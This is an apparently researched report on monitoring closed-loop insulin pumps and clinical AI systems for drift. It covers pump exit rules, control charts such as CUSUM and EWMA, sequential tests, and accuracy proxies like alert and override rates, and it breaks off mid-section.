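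Cyclical changes produce false alarms. The FDA lists daily body rhythms among the variations that a closed-loop device must handle, and meals among the disturbances. A line fitted through the rising half of a daily cycle can forecast a threshold crossing that never happens. Comparing the dose with the dose at the same hour on previous days helps, but many intensive care patients have not been on the pump long enough for this.

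A controller can also create a cycle by over-correcting, giving too much insulin, then too little, then too much. The slope may stay near zero while the swings grow. Patient B's rates go up, down, up and down, which could be noise or the start of this pattern. The FDA recommends showing users past as well as current delivery, partly so they can spot such oscillations. A hospital could add a second trend signal that tracks the size of the swings.

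A frozen sensor is harder to catch. If it sticks at the target, it leaves a flat record, as a faulty oximeter can on a neonatal unit. If it sticks high, the pump keeps adding insulin, and the dose rises just as it would for a patient who needs more. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5 home pump, warns users that falsely high readings can cause excessive insulin delivery, seizure, loss of consciousness or death, and that falsely low ones can stop insulin long enough to cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The nurse's first step after any warning about a rising dose should therefore be a blood test independent of the pump's sensor.

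### How home insulin devices decide that something is wrong

Home devices use simple trend signals on glucose. The 780G has an optional "Rise Alert", which sounds when sensor glucose rises at or above a preset rate. Other devices, such as Tandem's Control-IQ system, act on a forecast without alerting anyone. Control-IQ stops insulin if it predicts glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) in 30 minutes, and it may give a correction dose if it predicts glucose above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL).

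Some evidence suggests that the forecast itself helps. Early pumps stopped insulin when glucose reached a low limit, and later ones stopped it when they predicted that glucose would reach that limit. Pinnaro and Tansey report that people using the predictive pumps spent less time with low glucose. A false forecast does little harm in these pumps because the action is automatic and easy to reverse, but a forecast that calls a nurse away from another patient has to meet a higher standard.

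The rules that question automatic control itself are cruder. They measure how long the pump has been at an extreme:

| MiniMed 780G: what has happened | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Maximum automatic basal rate for seven hours | Prompts the user for a blood glucose reading |
| Minimum rate for three to six hours, depending on the reason | Prompts the user for a blood glucose reading |
| Four hours of basal insulin based on past delivery, without sensor readings | Ends automatic mode |

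These times come from Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G system user guide with Guardian 4 sensor*. The user must enter a reading from a separate meter to return to automatic basal delivery. If the user doesn't clear the alert within ten minutes, the pump may sound a siren. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* adds that automatic mode may also end if the user suspends all insulin for four hours or the sensor's transmitter disconnects.

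Asking for a meter reading is sensible because a falsely high sensor would drive the pump to its maximum and a falsely low one would drive it to its minimum. The independent test shows whether the sensor is wrong or the patient's needs have changed. But the request comes late for a trend signal. If the pump in the saturation table had the seven-hour rule, patient A's blood sugar would be about 15 mmol/L before the prompt appeared. That comparison is only illustrative, since the 780G delivers insulin under the skin of someone living at home. Blood sugar commonly stays high after a large meal in that setting, so a seven-hour wait avoids many pointless prompts. The 780G also has a separate alert for glucose that stays at 13.9 mmol/L (250 mg/dL) or more for three hours.

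The 780G sets its maximum rate automatically, according to the user guide, but the time-to-limit formula assumes a fixed limit. If the maximum rises with the patient's recent doses, a slow increase in dose may never bring the pump close to it, and only a comparison with a fixed baseline will reveal the change.

Insulet has gone further in keeping automatic control running. The Omnipod 5 used to sound an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alarm when high or low glucose did not resolve. Newer software replaces the alarm with an advisory to check blood glucose, and the pump stays in automated mode and keeps correcting during prolonged high glucose. Fierce Biotech reported the software's American launch in June 2026, after FDA clearance in December 2025.

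There is a good argument for the change, because someone whose glucose has been high for hours needs more insulin, and that is a bad time for the pump to stop adjusting the dose. But a forced exit gets the person's attention, while they can dismiss an advisory and go back to sleep. Continued automatic correction also won't help if the insulin is leaking from a loose tube. The evidence here doesn't settle which effect is larger. The case for continuing is weaker in intensive care than at home, because a trained nurse is nearby and can take over with better information than the pump has.

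### How many exits could a trend have predicted?

The best figures on how often automatic control ends come from the trial that tested the 780G's algorithm before approval. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) followed 157 adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes for about 90 days. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop and averaged 1.2 exits from it per week (1.6 for adolescents and 1.1 for adults). The trial had no comparison group, and some of the authors worked for Medtronic.

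About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, defined as midnight to 6 a.m. That period is a quarter of the day, so exits seem to have been about as frequent per hour at night as in the daytime. However, a handover at 3 a.m. is much harder for the user to deal with.

Carlson and colleagues give the most common reasons for leaving automatic mode. Users turned it off themselves 0.3 times a week. Another 0.3 exits a week followed a missed sensor calibration, and 0.2 followed an expired sensor. After a missed calibration or an expired sensor, the pump first ran on a "safe basal" rate and then timed out.

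Sensor expiry and missed calibrations can be predicted from a clock. A sensor's expiry time is known days ahead, and a countdown on the pump's screen would be more useful than any trend slope. Together these two reasons account for 0.5 of the 1.2 weekly exits, or roughly 40%. That share may be smaller on current devices, since Pinnaro and Tansey expected the 780G's improved sensor to need calibration only on its first day.

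That leaves at most 0.7 exits a week that a trend in doses or glucose might have predicted. Users chose to make 0.3 of these exits. Some may have turned automatic mode off because they saw glucose climbing and lost confidence in the pump, and others for unrelated reasons such as going swimming. The remaining 0.4 had various causes, which could include long periods at maximum or minimum delivery. The share of exits that a dose trend could have predicted is therefore between none and a little under 60%, and the published reasons do not allow a closer estimate.

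The exit rate also leaves out the most important cases, in which a pump stays in automatic mode while its user is in an unsafe state. The rate also depends on the rules for leaving automatic mode. In trials of the older MiniMed 670G, the median time in automatic mode ranged from 76% to 88% across age groups, and many users later stopped using the mode, partly because of its frequent exits and calibration requests. Medtronic designed the newer algorithm to exit less often. A fall in exits after a software update can therefore mean that control has improved, that the manufacturer has relaxed the rules, or both.

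Researchers could get a better answer from device logs. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices record their variables, every change of mode and every intervention by a clinician. Researchers could run a trend signal over the hours before each exit and over comparable hours with no exit, count the correct and false warnings, and measure the lead time between a warning and the crossing of the limit.

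This rule would probably give too many false warnings if it were checked every hour. When the dose is steady, the 95% interval for the slope will lie entirely above zero by chance in 2.5% of checks. With hourly checks, that is about four false warnings a week for each user, compared with at most 0.7 exits that the signal could have predicted. Also requiring the limit to be close would remove many of these warnings, but the correlation between successive doses would add some.

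## Trends across many patients

Checking the slope of one patient's dose every hour produces too many false warnings, and the problem grows when a hospital monitors a whole service. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, at first for factories. They use control charts, which plot a measure over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change.

Take a system that reads the record of every new patient and flags those at high risk. It sees 200 patients a day and flags 10% of them. Then something changes, and the share starts to rise by 0.2 percentage points a day. That amounts to two extra flags every five days, which nobody on the wards would notice. (The example is invented, and the same arithmetic works for any other share a hospital decides to plot.)

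Chance moves the daily count much more than the drift does. If patients are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily share is:

σ = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

A day at 8% or 12% is therefore ordinary, and a chart has to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points a day despite that variation.

### Three control charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart designed the simplest chart. It has a line at the baseline *p*₀ and limits three standard deviations away on each side:

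upper limit = *p*₀ + 3σ = 16.4%

One day outside the limits is a signal. If there were no noise, and the share was exactly 10.2% on day 1, 10.4% on day 2 and so on, it would cross the upper limit on day 32. The chart takes so long because it treats each day separately, so 31 slightly high days in a row don't add up to a signal.

A Shewhart chart works much better for sudden changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast screening AI that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed. The chart would show a jump of that size almost at once.

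The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries the past forward. Each day's value mixes the new result *x* with the previous average:

*E*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁

The weight λ is often 0.1, the value that *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* uses for people's ratings of their own mood. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the limit can be much closer to the baseline:

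upper limit = *p*₀ + *L*σ√(λ / (2 − λ))

With λ = 0.1 and *L* = 2.7, the limit is 11.3%, and the noise-free average crosses it on day 14. Smoothing the average a second time doesn't seem to help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found that the ordinary EWMA clearly beat the doubly smoothed version once monitoring had run for a while.

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the departures from the baseline. It first converts each result into standard deviations, *z*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *p*₀) / σ, and then updates a running total:

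*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The chart signals when *S* exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted from each departure before it is added to the total. Here *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low days doesn't offset a later rise. A second total, with −*z* in place of *z*, detects a fall.

In the example, *z* is below 0.5 for the first five days and the CUSUM stays at zero. The CUSUM reaches 0.07 on day 6 and grows faster every day after that.

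| Day | Share flagged | *z* | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.0% | 0.47 | 10.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 12.0% | 0.94 | 10.8% | 1.27 |
| 14 | 12.8% | 1.32 | 11.4% (signal) | 3.99 |
| 15 | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11.6% | 4.90 |
| 16 | 13.2% | 1.51 | 11.7% | 5.91 (signal) |
| 32 | 16.4% (Shewhart signal) | 3.02 | 14.7% | 34.9 |

### How often each chart is wrong

Moving a chart's limits closer together makes it signal sooner but also causes more false alarms, so the detection times in the table mean little without the false alarm rates. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of observations before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *Monitoring and early warning of ovarian cancer* calls these two values ARL₀ and ARL₁, and sets ARL₀ at 370, a common target.

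That number comes from the Shewhart chart. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) gives the chance of a false alarm with three-sigma limits as 0.27% for each observation, and 1 / 0.0027 is about 370. If only the upper limit counts, as in this example, the figure doubles to 740. For a one-sided CUSUM there is a good approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

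ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166 and Δ = shift − *k*

With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the result is about 940 days. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the result is about 10 days.

| Chart, upper limit only | Average days to a false signal | Average days to detect a lasting rise of one σ | Day of signal on the noise-free path |
|---|---|---|---|
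| Shewhart, three sigma | 740 | 44 | 32 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1, *L* = 2.7 | 740 | 10 | 14 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | 940 | 10 | 16 |

In this example, the CUSUM is faster than the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. It is no faster for a sudden rise of three standard deviations, which the Shewhart chart detects in two days on average and the CUSUM in two to three.

However, the noise-free path exaggerates the difference. By day 15 the true share is 13%, and random variation gives that day's count about a one in 11 chance of exceeding the Shewhart limit. With realistic noise, the Shewhart chart signals on about day 17 on average, and between day 9 and day 24 in eight cases out of ten. The CUSUM signals only slightly earlier than it would without noise, on about day 14.

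The Shewhart chart is fast partly because its limit allows extra false alarms. The 740-day figure assumes a normal distribution, but counts of flagged patients are skewed towards high values. With the upper limit at 33 flagged patients, the exact binomial calculation gives a false alarm about every 340 days. The CUSUM's interval also shrinks, to roughly 700 days. If the hospital raises the Shewhart limit to 34 patients, false alarms occur about every 650 days, and the average signal comes on about day 19. At these similar false-alarm rates, the CUSUM signals about five days earlier, before another 1,000 patients pass through the system.

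Many real drifts are slower than this one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes models for predicting death in hospital that stayed effective for more than a year before needing retraining. If the alert rate rose by 0.2 points a month instead of a day, the noise-free CUSUM would signal after about seven months and the Shewhart chart after more than two and a half years.

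Research on control charts has covered slow drift less thoroughly than sudden steps. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that run lengths were well documented for sudden steps, although real changes are often gradual. Decades later, *A DEWMA Based on Linear Prediction* still described the detection of small trends as under-researched.

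### Six points in a row

Many hospital charts have an additional rule, seemingly designed for slow drift, that counts a series of successive rises as a trend. The statistics company Analyse-it, in *Shewhart control chart rules*, lists six consecutive rising or falling points as a sign of "a trend or drift up or down". *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* reports that six is the most common choice, but that some authors recommend five or seven.

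The rule works badly because noise often reverses the order of neighbouring days. The difference between two neighbouring days' shares has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the drift adds only 0.2 points to that difference, so the share rises from one day to the next only about 53% of the time. Over the first 32 days of the drift, the chance of seeing six successive rising points is only about one in 15, and the chance of seeing seven is about one in 100.

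Davis and Woodall had already found in 1988 that the rule was ineffective against a steady trend. Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, confirmed this using simulated run charts, plots with a line at the median and no control limits. They simulated 1,000 charts of each length from 2 to 100 points and added a steady drift. Even when the mean rose by 0.3 standard deviations at every point, three times as fast as in the alert example, only about 20% of the 100-point charts triggered the trend rule. They called the rule "virtually useless" and recommended that hospitals stop using it.

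Two other rules caught the same drift almost every time within 20 points. One signals when too many successive points lie on the same side of the median, and the other when the line crosses the median too rarely. For a chart of 20 points, that means a run of more than seven points or fewer than six crossings. Each rule had a false signal rate of about 5% for a finished chart of a given length, but staff who check again after every new point will see more false signals. Anhøj and Olesen acknowledge this difference and say that the rules have worked well in their practice.

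The trend rule also adds false alarms. Six successive rising or falling points occur by chance about once in 420 days. A two-sided Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about every 370 days, so adding the rule shortens the interval between false alarms to roughly 200 days. The hospital would investigate nearly twice as many false alarms and catch almost no additional drift. Rules based on shorter runs produce even more false alarms. *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis*, another simulation study, found one widely used set of run chart rules to be of questionable value because it produced so many false positives.

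### A baseline that is wrong, or that moves

All of these run lengths assume that the hospital knows the true baseline, but the hospital has to estimate it. With 200 patients a day for 30 days, or 6,000 patients, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the true share is 10.4% and the hospital has entered 10%, the CUSUM adds up the difference every day, and the average time to a false signal drops from 940 days to about 220.

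Variation between days can cause the same trouble. Patients are not independent, since an outbreak or a busy clinic affects many of them on the same day. If the real standard deviation is 20% larger than the formula gives, the one-sided Shewhart chart gives a false signal about every 160 days and the CUSUM about every 230 days. A hospital should measure the variation between days during the baseline period. Some charts, such as the Laney p′ chart used for the Jordanian COVID-19 figures, widen their limits to allow for this variation.

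Regularly updating the baseline can hide the drift completely. Suppose the hospital compares each day with the average of the previous seven. If the share of patients flagged rises steadily by 0.2 points a day, that average is always 0.8 points behind. The CUSUM's allowance is half a standard deviation, or about 1.1 points, so without noise its total would stay at zero even as the share doubled. With a 30-day average, the gap is 3.1 points, which is enough for the CUSUM to detect but stays below the Shewhart limit.

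Teams have reasons to use recent data. The radiology AI programme in *State of the AI* checks usage, failures and data drift every week, and bases its limits for counts on earlier counts. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* uses a rolling 14-day window of hospital records, partly because its patients stayed just under two weeks on average. A short window for the current data is harmless as long as the baseline stays fixed. When a change such as a new scanner makes the old baseline obsolete, the hospital can set a new one, but it should record the reason and compare the new baseline with the original. Otherwise, small shifts across several resets can add up to a large drift that no chart shows.

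### Case mix and seasons

An alert rate can rise because the patients are sicker, even when nothing is wrong with the system. Risk adjustment accounts for this by giving each patient their own expected probability, and the chart then adds up the differences between what happened and what was expected.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a risk-adjusted CUSUM for two commercial products that read chest X-rays. For each finding, such as a collapsed lung, a model fitted to baseline cases estimated the probability *p* that the AI would report it in a patient of that age and sex. Each new X-ray then adds a score to the CUSUM. In the standard form of the method, the score is:

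*W* = *y* log *R* − log(1 − *p* + *Rp*)

Here *y* is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't, and *R* is the change in odds that the chart should detect. Luis and colleagues used *R* = 2 for over-reporting and *R* = 0.5 for under-reporting. With *R* = 2, a positive result in a patient with an expected probability of 10% adds 0.60, and a negative result subtracts 0.10. At 50%, a positive result adds 0.29 and a negative one subtracts 0.41. A run of positive results therefore moves the chart much less in patients who were likely to have them than in patients who weren't.

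No simple formula gives the limits when every patient has a different probability, so the researchers simulated 5,000 stable histories for each finding and chose the limit that about 5% of them crossed. They reported that the outputs of both products stayed stable for most findings. The study shows that a hospital can run such charts on products it didn't build, but it gives little evidence of how quickly the charts catch a real fault, because the researchers replayed old X-rays and no vendor updated its product during the study. The results also come from only one of the two hospital trusts, because the platform at the other kept the raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late.

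Adjustment can also hide a real problem. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested a mammography system on batches of images and, after the 100th batch, raised the share of women aged 80 or over and of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women in a single step and kept it there. The system performed worse for both groups, so overall sensitivity fell sharply although the algorithm was the same. A CUSUM detected the fall with few false alarms and a short delay. A chart adjusted for age and ethnicity could have shown nothing unusual even though more cancers were being missed, because the system was doing as badly as expected for those women. An adjusted chart helps show whether the AI has changed, and an unadjusted one shows whether patients as a group are getting worse results, so a hospital needs both.

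Case mix changes predictably with the seasons. A pneumonia detector will report more findings every winter, and a chart with one baseline for the whole year will signal every December. The hospital can compare each week with the same week in earlier years, or include the season in the model of expected results. Either approach needs at least one full year of data, and preferably several, because one bad influenza winter is a poor guide to the next. A new system has no seasonal baseline of its own in its first year, so someone has to interpret winter signals by hand.

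### Small hospitals and many charts

If the hospital in the alert example saw 20 patients a day instead of 200, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points. On the noise-free path, the CUSUM would signal on day 35 and the Shewhart chart on day 101, when the system would already be flagging 30% of patients. Tighter limits would speed up detection but add false alarms.

*AEGIS*, a proposed framework for supervising medical AI after approval, measured this effect on records from two hospitals. Its drift score applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, to 34 patient features. The researchers compared a reference set from Hospital A with 100 further batches from the same hospital and 100 from Hospital B. No batch from Hospital A caused a false alarm at the chosen threshold, but batches needed at least 500 patients for the score to flag every one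 from Hospital B.

The intensive care unit in the SAM study admits about 25 patients a week, so collecting 500 would take 20 weeks. The difference between two hospitals is also probably larger than the change within one hospital over a few months. Having no false alarms in 100 batches doesn't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean one or two false alarms a year with weekly checks.

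Small hospitals can pool their results with others that use the same system. In FAMOS, each hospital keeps its X-rays and shares only summary results. However, a fault at one site, such as a badly set scanner, has less effect on the pooled results and so is harder to detect.

Large hospitals, by contrast, are tempted to chart everything. A hospital that runs 20 independent CUSUM charts, each with a false signal every 940 days, will see a false signal about every 47 days. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This makes each test less sensitive, especially for small subgroups of patients, which already have little data.

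Some popular measures are unsuitable for small numbers of patients, whatever correction a hospital applies. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. With 50 people a day, the Population Stability Index, common in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days at its usual threshold. With 200 a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so on 0.2. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. But in the detailed results for batches of 50 to 200 people, the number of false alarms was the same with and without the correction, so this experiment is weak evidence of its benefit.

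A strict rule can also mean that a hospital's monitoring chart almost never signals. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes an AI in routine laboratory use that looks for remaining leukaemia cells. In six months, 26 of 874 samples fell outside the expected range, mostly as isolated cases. The laboratory defined drift as five or more samples deviating in the same direction on one day, which never happened. 874 samples in six months is about seven per working day, so most of a day's samples would have had to deviate to meet this definition. The rule can detect a sudden equipment failure but would probably miss a slow drift.

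### Formal tests and continuous checking

Most hospitals have no such rules. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argues that formal hypothesis tests with stated error rates should replace it. A manufacturer would then have to say in advance how often its monitoring would raise a false alarm and how often it would miss a real change.

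Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since release, with "no change" as the starting assumption. If the answer is yes, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

*H*₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ, against *H*₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

*M*₀ and *M*₁ are the model's performance, such as its accuracy, before and after release. Clinicians choose τ as the smallest loss of performance that would matter to patients. If the model fails the second test, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects confirmed diagnoses for them and recalibrates the model. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that confirmed diagnoses are often late, expensive or missing, and that tests on many variables at once can have little statistical power.

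Another weakness of an ordinary test is that its error rate applies to a single look at the data. A hospital that tests each day's patients at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 uneventful days. Sequential tests solve this by including the repeated looks in the calculation.

The oldest of these tests is the sequential probability ratio test. For each result, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely that result is if there has been a change than if there hasn't, and adds it to a running total. The test stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are log 19 and −log 19, or about ±2.9. A CUSUM is in effect the same test, restarted from zero whenever the evidence favours no change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that researchers applied sequential tests retrospectively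 to two British scandals: the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol, and the family doctor Harold Shipman's murders of his patients.

Newer methods let a hospital check at any time, for as long as it likes. One of them works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with one pound. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 pounds is at most one in 20. A hospital that raises an alarm at 20 pounds therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, however often it checks. A CUSUM, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

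The guarantee slows detection. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting method produced no false alarms on artificial data but took 20% longer to detect real changes. For patients, that delay may be worse than an occasional unnecessary investigation. Dolin and colleagues recommend this family of methods mainly for hospitals that run many monitors at once, where the methods can limit the share of alarms that are false.

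The main objection to formal tests is that a statistically significant change may be clinically trivial. Suppose a hospital network compares 100,000 patients before a date with 100,000 after it and finds that the alert rate rose from 10.0% to 10.4%. The change is highly significant (p ≈ 0.003), but it amounts to only four more alerts per 1,000 patients. In a clinic with 200 patients in each period, a rise from 10% to 15% would not be significant, even though it means 50% more alerts.

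The tolerance τ resolves this objection for performance but not for the first stage, which has no tolerance and will find trivial differences in any large data set. The test can also fail to flag an AI system whose estimated loss exceeds the tolerance. Suppose clinicians accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity, and the measured loss is 6 points with a standard error of 2. The test does not reject *H*₀, because the true loss could easily be below 5. It assumes the loss is acceptable unless there is strong evidence otherwise. A hospital could reverse this assumption and require evidence that the loss is acceptable. That is safer for patients, but a small hospital might never have enough confirmed diagnoses for its system to pass.

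The choice between these options depends on how much harm a missed disease or an unnecessary alert does, so it can't be made on statistics alone. Rotalinti and colleagues report that a working group of the British medicines regulator recommends assessing a drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. By these criteria, a small, rapid worsening in a sepsis alert could deserve a faster response than a large but harmless change in patients' ages.

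### Comparisons of the methods

A hospital choosing a method would want to know each one's detection delay and false alarms on clinical records, but few studies come close to providing this. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined both for a CUSUM that tracked differences in error rates between patient groups. They tested it at several alarm thresholds on 16 simulated diseases, including asthma and sepsis. At the reference threshold, it gave 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts.

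These errors depended much more on which random set of patients the simulation had generated than on the disease, and the sets that produced the false alarms were different from those that produced seven of the eight misses. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one group of patients does not transfer to another. Their data were synthetic, but the effect of a small error in the baseline suggests that the cause they identify would also operate in real hospitals. Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, make a similar point about hospital laboratories, where classical charts perform differently from one blood test to another.

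Studies outside medicine compare more methods, but how the methods rank depends on their settings. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranked CUSUM and ADWIN, a method that adjusts the length of its own comparison window, among the fastest detectors. It found the Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, slower but less prone to false alarms. *What Changed?* tried to adjust each detector so that it gave no false alarms on stable data. At those settings, Page–Hinkley missed every real drift on one standard artificial data set, and ADWIN missed 60%. Two other detectors gave false alarms at every setting.

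A hospital can compare candidate charts on its own records. It can replay a stable year of data through each chart, adjust the limits until all of them give the same number of false alarms, and then add an artificial drift of the smallest size that clinicians would want to know about. The delay before each chart detects the drift is more relevant to the hospital than a published ranking, because it is measured on the hospital's own patients.

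## Which outputs give warning before accuracy is known

Even a fast control chart can't detect a change before its data arrive, and accuracy is usually the last measure available because someone must first establish what each patient really had. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* notes that this can require following patients for several years and giving them tests they would not otherwise need. In British breast screening, a cancer that everyone missed may be found only when the woman notices a lump, or at her next appointment three years later.

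If the AI works alone, its accuracy may never be known. Radiology departments check quality partly by auditing discrepancies between reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that these audits end once radiologists stop reading the images.

Hospitals therefore watch proxies for accuracy that are available immediately. Any of these proxies can change for reasons other than a fall in accuracy, or stay the same while accuracy falls.

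### Alert rates, scores and confidence

The alert rate (for an image reader, the share of positive findings) is the easiest proxy for accuracy to obtain, because any system that keeps a log can produce it daily. It rises or falls sharply when a new scanner or laboratory method moves many scores across the alert threshold. It also shifts with case mix and when a hospital changes which alerts it passes on.

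In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every prediction of BEACON, an AI that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, for 212 patients over 114 days at the University Hospital of Bern. BEACON raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission. Doctors were already at the bedside then, and the alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors the first-hour alarms. A chart of the alerts doctors received would have shown a drop of about a sixth, although neither the AI nor the patients had changed.

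The alert rate can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose a system flags 150 of every 1,000 patients, 80 of them correctly. If it begins to miss 20 of those 80 and wrongly flags 20 other patients, the alert rate is still 15%, but the share of correct alerts falls from 53% to 40%.

The distribution of scores contains more information. If the alert threshold is 0.60, a hospital can see typical scores fall from 0.70 to 0.62 before any alert is lost. In Bern, BEACON's predicted risk fell as its laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The lower scores reflected older information, not safer patients, and staff at the bedside could not see the problem. The researchers could find it because the log linked each score to its inputs and to what happened later.

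Scores can also keep their usual pattern while their meaning changes. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients correctly by risk, but their probabilities drifted from the true rates of injury. A doctor who acted on every predicted risk above 20% would eventually have treated too many patients or too few.

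If an AI is well calibrated, it is right nine times in ten when its stated confidence is 90%, so its average confidence over a month's patients estimates the share it got right. This estimate can mislead when a disease is rare. If ten of 1,000 women had cancer and an AI called all 1,000 healthy with 99% confidence, its estimated accuracy would be 99% even though it had missed every cancer.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that deals with this by calibrating confidence separately for each class of result. It is meant mainly for changes in how images are taken. Like any method of this kind, it depends on a calibration from earlier patients remaining correct for new ones, which is least certain when something has changed.

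An AI refers the cases in its grey zone to a clinician. The share it refers depends on the same scores and can also shrink while the AI misses more disease. But a clinician looks at every referred case, so the hospital soon has a second opinion to compare with later results, though only for the hard cases.

### Disagreement and overrides

When clinicians read the same cases as the AI, the hospital can count how often they disagree with it. Luis and colleagues did this in their chest X-ray study. Four readers at each of the two hospital trusts looked at 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. They accepted the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding, and otherwise rejected it.

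At the first trust, agreement stayed at around 72%. At the second, it began at about 70%, and the fitted trend rose to a little over 80% by the end. The first trust's readers were experienced radiographers with dedicated time, while the second's were senior trainees who did the sessions around clinical work and on-call duties.

The increase could mean that the trainees had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses. They also did not balance the sessions for difficulty, so easier X-rays could have contributed. When they charted each reader separately, one moved toward more agreement and another toward less, but no reader crossed the control limits.

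A fall in disagreement between clinicians and the AI is an ambiguous signal, so a hospital shouldn't take it as evidence that the AI has improved. A rise is somewhat easier to interpret, because clinicians may have recognised a change in a disease that the algorithm has no information about. But they may also be wrong, or reacting to a change in guidelines.

The override rate counts how often staff dismiss an alert or reject a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists it among the indicators that hospitals should define in advance, along with alert volume and response time, but offers no evidence that it tracks accuracy. The rate can be misleading because tired staff override correct alerts as well as false ones. If they already dismiss 90% of alerts, the rate has little room to rise when the AI gets worse. It also does not detect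 missed patients, because staff cannot override an alert that the system never gave.

The text of complaints can be more useful than the number of complaints, because it includes a reason. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) advises hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report when the model doesn't match their own judgement, and to tell those clinicians what happened to the report.

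### Does drift predict a loss of accuracy?

Researchers disagree about how much a hospital can conclude from a change in a proxy. Those who favour monitoring drift argue that the tools work, and that a hospital that waits for diagnoses will act only after patients have been harmed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, which drew on a collection of 186,266 retinal photographs, concluded that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. The study was a simulation, and it recommended next testing the tools on shifts that a deployed system had already encountered.

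*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It found that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect data drift, and argued that hospitals should therefore monitor the inputs too. But the same finding can also count against monitoring inputs, because if the inputs change and performance does not, an alarm may send staff looking for a problem that isn't there.

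Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this question directly on two public AI models that look for disease in chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers, called the internal representation, and a final layer combines them into a score for each disease. The researchers compared a monitor that followed a summary of the representation with one that followed five of the disease scores.

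First, they changed the representation in ways that the final layer ignores. If the layer multiplies the representation *h* by a matrix *W*, then any change δ for which *W*δ = 0 leaves the scores alone:

*W*(*h* + δ) = *Wh* + *W*δ = *Wh*

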